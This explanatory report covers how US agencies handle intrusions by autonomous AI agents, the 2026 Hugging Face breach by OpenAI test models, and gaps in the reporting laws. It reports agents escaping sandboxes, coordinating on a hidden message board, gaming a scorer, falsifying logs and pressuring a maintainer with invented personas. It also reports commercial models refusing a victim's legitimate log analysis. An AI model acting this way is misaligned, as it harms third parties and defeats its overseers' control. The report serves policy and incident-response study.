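# How US Agencies Respond to Cyber Intrusions by Autonomous AI Systems, and Where the Law Falls Short

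## What an AI-run intrusion is and which federal agencies deal with it

An AI-run intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system in which an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps. Until recently, a person typed the commands or wrote the program that issued them in nearly every break-in. That changed in the United States during 2026. Attackers, some working for foreign states, began to hand large parts of their work to AI agents. Several of the biggest AI companies also disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the systems of real organisations without being told to. Federal agencies divide the work of handling both kinds of intrusion under an arrangement that dates from 2016.

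### Models, agents and sandboxes

The AI models discussed in this report are very large mathematical functions. A company, called the developer, trains a model on text and other data until it can continue a piece of text usefully, for example by answering a question or writing a computer program. By itself, a model only produces output. Engineers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to tools through ordinary software called a harness. Someone gives the agent a goal, and the model outputs a command, such as one to list the files on a machine. The harness runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next command. This loop can run through thousands of commands without anyone approving each one. The person or company that runs the agent is its operator. A developer testing its own model is both developer and operator, which matters a good deal for the law.

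Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can hack by having it attack practice targets inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. If the isolation has a gap, the model's commands can reach real computers. People call this an escape, which is slightly misleading because the model itself usually stays on the developer's machines and only its commands get out. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports remarks by Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who explained that the most capable models need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety concerns, has claimed instead that a deployed model would copy itself to thousands of computers and nobody could unplug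 it. Tait's argument is stronger than Coxon's for the largest models, though smaller ones can run on much more modest hardware. The difference matters to anyone responding to an intrusion, because a developer can stop a model that runs only in its own data centre.

### How an agent comes to break in

In the most familiar case, a person uses AI agents as tools for an attack. For example, a user of the Chinese tool Artex describes a goal in words, and agents turn it into commands and execute them with little further human help, according to *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence, calls such tools agentic offensive frameworks. Investigators can still look for a human intruder with a motive.

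An outsider can also hijack an agent that an organisation runs itself. For instance, if a company's agent reads incoming mail, someone might send an email with hidden instructions that cause the agent to send back confidential files. Here too a person intends harm, but the agent belongs to the victim and uses access that the victim gave it.

A developer's own model can also break into a third party's systems without being told to. That happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, recounts that Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported similar events. Many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands more may have occurred over the summer. Nobody has a count, which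 is unsurprising if the test environments lacked outside monitoring, as cybersecurity experts have said.

An uninstructed break-in of this kind fits poorly with rules written for human intruders. Liability under the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), depends on what a person knew and intended. A model is not legally a person, and its developer may have intended only a test. Investigators normally search the victim's machines for traces of a hidden adversary. Here the best evidence, the full record of the model's commands, may be on the servers of a company that investigators can locate, and that company may be eager to help or worried about a lawsuit. Most duties to report an intrusion fall on victims, but the developer may learn of it first, or neither may notice it.

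Some security specialists see less novelty. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor what agents do, restrict their permissions and detect odd behaviour, and that the trade-off between these controls and speed and capability is "a familiar cybersecurity challenge". Hartman is probably right about prevention, but it is harder to determine who is accountable for an intrusion that those controls failed to prevent. Federal agencies took a middle position in their October 2026 voluntary guidance on securing test environments. In a passage Johnson quotes, they wrote that the summer's incidents confirmed the importance of traditional security practice and also raised "novel considerations for incident prevention, response, and reporting".

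Victims can rarely tell in the first hours which of these situations they face. Several US banks have said they cannot distinguish a rogue AI agent from one accessing an account on a customer's behalf (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

### Who does what

Federal agencies can start responding before anyone knows who or what the intruder is, because the government divides the work by task. The division comes from *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41), which President Barack Obama signed on July 26, 2016. Lisa Monaco, then the president's homeland security adviser, said it would help answer a question that companies and citizens often asked: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*. The agencies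 pursue the following lines of work at the same time.

| Line of work | Who leads | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Asset response | Department of Homeland Security, today through CISA | Technical help for the victim, repair of the weakness, warnings to others who share it, faster recovery |
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force | Investigation at the victim's site, evidence, attribution, links to other incidents, a search for further victims, disruption of the intruder |
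| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | Shared intelligence, analysis of trends, identification of gaps in knowledge |
| Effect on a critical industry | The federal agency responsible for that sector | Coordination of the government's efforts to understand the damage to business and operations |

Suppose an AI agent broke into a hospital's network. CISA would offer to help the hospital close the entry point and would look for other hospitals with the same weakness. The FBI would collect the logs and try to trace where the commands came from. The Department of Health and Human Services, which is responsible for the health sector, would track how the outage affected patients. The hospital would deal with its lawyers, customers and the press itself, typically without government involvement if it is private.

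Sector agencies are easy to confuse with regulators. The 2016 text uses the term "sector-specific agencies", while newer documents, including CISA's announcement of work on a revised response plan, use "Sector Risk Management Agencies" and list regulators separately. The Treasury, for example, is the sector agency for finance, but it is the Federal Reserve and other supervisors that can make binding demands of a bank. Artificial intelligence is not among the sixteen critical sectors in NSM-22, the White House's 2024 memorandum on infrastructure. A sector regulator will therefore usually become involved because it regulates the victim, and a developer whose model caused the intrusion may have no such regulator.

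PPD-41 covers cyber incidents whether or not the attacker is human. It defines a "cyber incident" as any event on a network, or conducted through one, that puts the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them at risk, now or imminently. The definition places no limit on who or what causes the event, and the directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity, so an intrusion by a model under test clearly qualifies. The directive formally assigns lead agencies only for a "significant" incident, one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. For smaller incidents, the same lines of work apply, and each agency acts under its ordinary legal authority, which the directive does not change.

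For a significant incident, the agencies normally coordinate through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body of the lead agencies and, where useful, private companies. The National Security Council's senior committees can order the creation of a group, and two or more participating agencies can also request one. The government must form one when the incident affects an infrastructure operator whose failure could reasonably be catastrophic for a region or the country. A developer could presumably join as a private participant.

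PPD-41 fits the developer less well. It has categories for affected entities, which receive help and discretion, and threat sources, which the FBI pursues. The stated reason for giving the FBI the lead is that significant incidents often involve at least the possibility of a foreign state. A domestic company whose model broke in by accident does not fit easily into either category. Responders generally defer to the affected entity on whether to inform other companies and the public, and in a case like Hugging Face's, that most naturally means the victim. But if the sandbox failure also harmed the developer's own systems, both companies could ask for the same deference and want different things. The directive also binds only federal agencies, and it gives them no new power to make a developer hand over its logs or stop a test.

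PPD-41 appears to still be in force. A presidential directive stays in force until a later president revokes or replaces it, and no published replacement is known. PYMNTS, citing the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, reported that Trump administration officials planned to review and possibly revise PPD-41 alongside a new national cyber strategy.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out in more detail how agencies and companies should work together under the directive. Its last final version dates from 2016, two years before Congress created CISA. CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) promised an approved update by the end of 2024. That December, CISA instead released the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment marked as not representing the government's final position. In August 2025, CISA's web page for the plan still offered the draft, with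 the comment period closed. Unless a final version has since appeared without much notice, the 2016 plan remains in effect, and it was written when there was no reason to consider AI agents.

### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

Federal documents from late 2026 often use the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". President Donald Trump ordered the change on September 29, 2026, in Executive Order 14434. The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy papers across the executive branch but does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

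For now, SI has the same legal meaning as AI: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, given objectives set by people. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network while pursuing a test goal still fits this definition, since a person set the goal. The definition may change. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the statutory text.

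AI companies use the single word "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. CISA's use of "SI systems" does not imply that any system has reached that level. Usage within government is also inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms on the same State Department web page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Since California has its own reporting law for AI developers, a company may have to describe the same intrusion in different terms to federal and state agencies.

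### The newer bodies

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) works on testing and standards for AI models. It is very probably the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISSI wrote the October guidance on sandboxes with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

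The NSA, the military's signals intelligence agency, has special responsibility for national security systems, though it leads none of the lines of work in PPD-41. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on protecting these systems describes them as those that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. The NSA's director is their National Manager under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, so an AI agent inside a classified network would be the agency's concern from the start.

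Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its members also include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement tasks the group with coordinating federal AI policy and consulting companies, infrastructure operators and the public, but not with incident response. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked Clayton to have the task force set security standards for autonomous agents and to put CISA in charge of spreading AI-powered defensive tools among banks, hospitals, utilities and government agencies. Clayton had not commented on the letter, according to Greig and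 Smalley.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, an older White House body, advises the president on cybersecurity and worked with CISA on the draft response plan. Geller (2026) reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Cairncross, the office's director, was leaving in November 2026 after clashing with other officials over AI security.

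## How the Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI's models

Hugging Face and OpenAI together traced the July 2026 intrusion to OpenAI's models, apparently without help from any federal agency. They made the connection on July 20, a week after the agents' last recorded action, during an exchange that OpenAI had started for a different reason. The fullest account is the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on August 26. OpenAI had reason to word an account of its own failure carefully, but it had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check key findings, and Hugging Face has published its own evidence, which overlaps with much of the report.

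### Warning signs from May to early July

The intrusion began during tests with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox without direct internet access, but agents could still install software packages through an internal server running Artifactory, a JFrog product. The agents escaped the sandbox through that server, and the server's name later helped to identify them.

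The first signs appeared during ordinary training on May 8, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required Google Drive files it could not access. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent that was also missing a file left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into what OpenAI calls a message board.

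By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server. Others got out through a second service that day. They used six Hugging Face access tokens, which work much like passwords and were already exposed online, to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. Around the same time, one of its internal teams saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

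On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the Artifactory server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic caused a server outage. Responders then discovered the takeover, took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Cyber testing resumed on July 7.

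OpenAI held much of the evidence before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to its report, one team had seen the message board in May and responders had described it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of it or grasp its significance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is plausible, but it was made in hindsight, using a system that OpenAI expanded after learning what to look for.

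### The intrusion of July 8–13

Agents reached the internet again on July 8. In several test runs, they began looking for material on Hugging Face, which seemed likely to host datasets and solutions related to their tasks. On July 9, they took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public and sent many of their later commands through it. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for the other agents.

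The break-in itself began early on Saturday, July 11, when agents obtained internal secrets through the service that processes datasets uploaded by users. That afternoon they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server process to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. On July 13 they copied private source code.

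OpenAI reported that agents ran code on 41 production dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging platform. Hugging Face's technical timeline, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and the afternoon of July 13, most of which failed. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, pointed out that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service in a simulation mode that changes nothing (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

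The figure of 17,600 probably understates the activity. Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover, mainly from logs the agents left on the Modal customer's machine. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates from OpenAI's internal records that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. That would average only about 25 actions per agent, very few for software that can run for many hours. Some of the 700 may have contributed only messages and advice, but the agents very likely also ran commands through routes that left no record on that machine.

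### From the disclosure to the admission

Hugging Face detected the compromise through a monitoring system that uses AI models to sort security signals. The company announced the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), having already reported it to law enforcement. Its staff could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from the thousands of actions spread over many short-lived sandboxes and from signs of a software harness built for security research. They did not know which model the system used, or even whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a model that anyone can download.

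Safety filters slowed Hugging Face's analysis of the attack logs. The commercial AI models it tried first, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on its own machines, and finished in hours a reconstruction that would normally have taken days. A victim without the hardware or staff to do this would have had much less evidence to compare with other organizations' records.

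OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of the data it stored there. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts this contact on July 16, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, but the later technical report gives July 17.) At this point the two companies together held nearly all the information needed to identify the source, but neither had a reason to compare its information with the other's.

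Around noon UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of access rights connected with Artifactory. By then, agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. They had not yet seen a link to Hugging Face, but while investigating they found that agents in an earlier run had been keeping files in an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI identifies only as Organization 1. The account belonged to a real user whose credentials had leaked.

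On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion into its own systems. The next day, OpenAI publicly named its models in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026).

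### The evidence that made the match

Each company held a set of clues, and three items appeared in both sets.

The first evidence linking the intrusion to OpenAI's models was an overlap in the stolen credentials the two companies had found. Two organisations that find an intruder holding the same secret may be dealing with the same intruder, but the match does not prove it, because credentials can leak to several people at once. The agents had found some of theirs in public places where anyone could have picked them up. OpenAI concluded only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

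Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had turned up the host name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. A host name is a label that computers use to find a machine on a network. An intruder is unlikely to have planted this one to mislead investigators, because OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over the same server.

The storage account at Organization 1 also appeared in both investigations. This alone was weak evidence too, because the leaked login was in a public archive and a stranger could also have used it. But if all three matches were a coincidence, a stranger must have used the same leaked account as OpenAI's agents, held the same stolen credentials and left the name of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's systems, all in the same week. OpenAI's records of its test runs, which contain the agents' commands, later removed any serious doubt.

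It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the host name, or whether anyone there recognised it before July 20. If it was in the logs on July 16, Hugging Face could in principle have asked OpenAI about it four days earlier. But a host name is easy to overlook among 17,000 events. Hugging Face was also looking for an attacker and had no particular reason to suspect one of its own customers.

### Where the two companies' accounts differ

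The two companies' first public accounts seemed to describe different break-ins because each company started with the part it could see best. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face traced the entry to a malicious dataset, while OpenAI cited stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Later reports mostly reconcile the two accounts. Agents used exposed user credentials to get onto the platform, then uploaded datasets that gave them access to the servers behind it.

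The accounts differ more on how OpenAI found out. In a passage about the attack on Hugging Face in its July 21 statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the August report, the team discovered an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face only on July 20, using information that Hugging Face supplied. The August version is the better guide to how far to rely on developers to notice such intrusions themselves.

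The companies also describe the intrusion differently. The first action Hugging Face recovered dates from July 9, and its figures for customer data are narrow and reassuring. OpenAI's account starts on July 8, when agents reached the internet, and dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to between July 11 and 13. OpenAI also gives more detail about how far agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to its report, an agent changed a private code repository and triggered an automated process there, although nobody merged or released the change. Hugging Face had announced on July 16 that its published software was clean. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the July 16 notice would have underestimated how close the agents came to altering published software.

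The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half days altogether, and the 17,600 actions include the preparations. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) somewhat confusingly describes an agent as having been inside for about that long before it carried out the 17,600 actions.

Accounts differ on why the agents targeted Hugging Face. Both companies concluded that the agents wanted to cheat by obtaining the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' written reasoning, found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without Hugging Face within hours of starting the message board. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems better supported, because it rests on about 1,300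 transcripts, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from the commands that reached it. Neither explanation involves an intention to harm Hugging Face.

### Machine, model and responsible party

Attributing an intrusion used to mean finding the machine it came from and then the person using that machine. When an AI system carries out the intrusion, investigators have to identify the machines that sent the commands, the model that generated them, and the person or company legally responsible for running that model. Different organisations usually hold the records for each.

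To identify the machines involved, investigators need the victim's server logs, with times, account names and network addresses, and the logs of every other machine the commands passed through. Hugging Face's logs led first to a Modal customer whose only mistake was leaving a program unprotected. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from the customer's machine and matched them with its own. OpenAI's host name and the storage account then pointed to where the commands had come from before they reached that machine.

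Identifying the model requires a record that connects each command to the output of a particular version of a particular model. Only whoever ran the model, or the company that hosts it if it is commercial, is likely to have that record. A victim may recognise an agent by its speed and persistence, as Hugging Face did, but will struggle to tell which model is behind it. This intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The two models shared methods over the message board, and at one point a GPT-5.6 agent repeated a break-in technique that the other model had used first. To Hugging Face, the same commands could have come from either model. Its timeline mostly refers to "the agent", while OpenAI's records show hundreds of agents.

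OpenAI did not at first specify how many models were involved. Its July 21 statement named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" as part of a combination. Greg Brockman, its president, told Forlini that OpenAI had mentioned two of the different models in that combination. The August report puts the total at two.

Identifying the responsible party depends on people and contracts, and requires records of who started the run, what instructions and safeguards it had, who could have stopped it, and what those people knew. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so its admission settled most of these questions. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. An investigator would want both that prompt and the June 27 advice to let an earlier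 run continue, because they are relevant to what OpenAI asked for and what it could have foreseen.

A company can settle the first two levels without settling the third. Anthropic's incidents, which came to light later in July, happened in tests run with an outside contractor, Irregular. Anthropic identified the models easily. It attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular over whether the test environment had internet access, but which company was responsible, and for what, depends on contracts and messages that server logs don't contain.

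### Who discovered the other cases

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In the other 2026 cases with a published account of the discovery, the organisation testing the model detected the activity and connected it to AI agents.

| Case | Whose models | Who ran the test | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face found the intrusion; the two companies identified the source together |
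| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Anthropic with Irregular | Anthropic, in a search of old records in July |
| A further organisation, January | Anthropic | Not stated in Anthropic's summary | Anthropic, in August, after its first search had missed it |
| An outside company, disclosed in August | Meta | Irregular | Not stated in Meta's announcement |
| Users and projects on GitHub, July | Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | The institute's own security team |

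Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the clearest example of victims being unaware of an intrusion. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Within a day it had identified three intrusions, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. When it published its account on July 30, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

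In the most serious case, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had downloaded and run it by then. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used. That company had not been a target, and it would have had difficulty tracing the package to an AI test even if it had noticed the theft. A third model scanned around 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

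Anthropic's search also shows that a developer can easily overlook its own intrusions. In August, while collecting transcripts for outside reviewers, Anthropic found a set of runs that had had internet access without the company's knowledge. They included a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, that had gone unrecognised for about seven months.

Meta revealed less. It announced in early August that a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular had let one of its models onto the internet, where the model exploited a weakness in another company's service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Meta promised a report once its investigation was complete. OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents involving its models in tests by Irregular and by the UK institute. Irregular therefore worked on tests that led to incidents at three developers,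 which suggests that investigators should also ask testing contractors for their logs. Google has also reported a similar event, according to Johnson, but there appears to be no detailed public account of who discovered it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen of these came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it.

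On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, much faster than in the OpenAI or Anthropic cases. But the activity had started three days earlier, and general network monitoring, rather than a tool designed to watch the agents, caught it. The maintainer could see suspicious code and pushy strangers, but only AISI could know that a model it was testing was behind them.

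These cases are a skewed sample, known because a victim happened to keep good logs or because a tester looked for intrusions and disclosed what it found. Anthropic looked because OpenAI had admitted to an intrusion, and OpenAI found its link to the Hugging Face intrusion because Hugging Face had disclosed it. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, several of the other cases might well have remained unknown.

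### What would defeat tracing

Tracing an intrusion can start only once somebody notices that something is wrong, which is getting harder where AI agents are legitimate visitors. Customers increasingly use agents to access their bank accounts, and some US banks report that they cannot tell these from rogue agents. Both may log in with a valid password and carry out a quick series of ordinary steps. Senators Cantwell and Rounds cited the banks' reports in their November letter to Clayton, according to Greig and Smalley. Hugging Face had a similar problem, since the first credentials that the agents used there belonged to real users. The agents' later behaviour revealed the intrusion, but an agent that only read a few account balances might never do anything so conspicuous.

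Investigators would lose their most useful source of evidence if an attacker used a downloadable model, because the developer receives no record of what the model does on someone else's machines. Hugging Face noticed this privacy as a side benefit when safety filters led it to use GLM-5.2, since none of the attack data, or the credentials in it, left its systems. An attacker would get the same privacy. Investigators might find the attacker's machine and recover the model from it, but no company would have a complete transcript or be able to report that it recognized the stolen credentials. Even correctly identifying the model would do little to identify the attacker, because thousands of people may have downloaded the same file.

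Investigators have more steps to trace when an intrusion runs through rented or borrowed infrastructure. OpenAI's models used four accounts on four outside services in connection with the Hugging Face attack, as well as public websites for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots. Each service belongs to a different company, which keeps its own logs and may be more or less willing to help. In many ordinary intrusions, some of these companies are outside the United States. Suspicion can also fall on the wrong company. Early reports suggested that Modal itself had been breached, but Hugging Face then clarified that Modal's infrastructure was intact and that the opening was in a customer's program.

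Intruders and responders can both destroy the evidence needed to trace an attack. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack in detail largely because agents had left logs on the Modal customer's machine, which a more careful intruder would have deleted. Responders typically wipe affected machines and reinstall their software, as OpenAI did with some of its own, and lose anything they have not copied first. OpenAI had saved the old Artifactory server's storage and took steps to preserve the files at Organization 1. Those files contained the credentials used to make the match.

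A log may also be wrong, because some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both findings can be true if OpenAI keeps a second record that agents cannot reach. An outside investigator would need to establish which record a company had handed over. This problem is new, since investigators have usually been able to rely on a developer's logs of its own software.

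The remaining obstacle is that a developer may find the evidence and not report it. If OpenAI had said nothing, investigators might still have traced the intrusion to the company, because its host name was in Hugging Face's logs. But they would have had trouble learning which models were involved, what instructions the models had, and that the incident had begun as a test. In Anthropic's cases, silence would probably have hidden everything, because the victims it contacted had noticed nothing.

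A developer's silence could also turn an accident into an international crisis. Schneier thinks the same intrusion would have caused one if it had come from a Chinese company's model. Hugging Face's logs would have looked much the same as they did on July 16, showing a skilled intruder, stolen credentials and private source code copied over a weekend. The developer's own transcripts could have ruled out a deliberate attack more firmly than anything in the victim's records.

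## Who must report an AI-run intrusion, to whom and how fast

In July 2026, no federal law clearly required OpenAI to tell the government, or even Hugging Face, that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Federal reporting duties fall almost entirely on the organisation that suffers an intrusion, and the broadest of them has not taken effect. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents, but the California and New York definitions mostly concern deaths, injuries and enormous losses. An AI agent can therefore break into a company's computers and copy private files without anyone having a clear duty to report it.

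| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Companies in critical sectors | A serious cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Final rule not in force |
| Federal information security law | Federal civilian agencies | A possible compromise of an agency system | One hour; seven days to tell Congress of a major incident | CISA and Congress | In force |
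| Securities disclosure rule | Companies with publicly traded shares | An incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
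| New York's RAISE Act | The largest of those developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the state Department of Financial Services | From January 1, 2027 |

### CIRCIA and the wait for a final rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022, but Congress left the details to CISA, and companies need not comply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. A major federal rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, so companies will almost certainly not have to comply with CIRCIA before 2027.

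Once the rule is in force, a covered company will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The ransom deadline matters when criminals use AI agents for extortion, but it would rarely apply to a model that escapes a test, since none of the escapes described so far involved a demand for money.

It is still uncertain which companies and incidents the final rule will cover. In the sixteen critical sectors, the 2024 proposal would cover most companies too large to count as small businesses, plus some smaller ones. CISA estimated the total at about 316,000 organisations. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, looked for clues to the final version in CISA's June meetings with industry.

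The proposed reporting duty is the same whether the intruder is a human or an AI. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's records system, the hospital would have to report it just as it would report an attack by a criminal gang. The law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a rule for companies that "become victims of cybersecurity incidents", but the proposal has no matching duty for a company whose model caused one.

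Relying on victims to report is a serious weakness for AI-run intrusions, because victims often don't notice them. For the organisations that learned of a break-in only when Anthropic contacted them, the 72-hour reporting period would not have started until then. CIRCIA lets CISA demand information from a covered company that seems to have left an intrusion unreported, and subpoena the company if it doesn't answer, but this power also applies only to victims.

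For now, reporting to CISA is voluntary for private companies. Mascellino reports that in November 2026 CISA released a more detailed form, with separate categories for malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. An intrusion by a model under test would presumably fall under hacking techniques, but CISA could not tell from that category alone whether a person had directed the model. An intrusion in which an outsider hijacks a company's own agent is harder to classify, because the agent behaves much like a disloyal employee.

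### Agencies, public companies and holders of personal data

Federal civilian agencies are the only organisations that must already report incidents to CISA. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 and CISA's guidelines, an agency must report within one hour of its security staff identifying a possible compromise. It must also tell Congress within seven days about a major incident, such as one likely to harm national security or public confidence. The law's definition of an incident includes a violation of "acceptable use policies", so it could cover an AI agent that misuses a public website without bypassing any access controls.

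The SEC's 2023 rule protects investors. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company cannot unreasonably delay that decision, but the attorney general can postpone the disclosure to protect national security or public safety. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. A public company whose AI model harmed only another party would therefore probably not have to report the incident under this rule, though it might have to tell investors about a resulting lawsuit.

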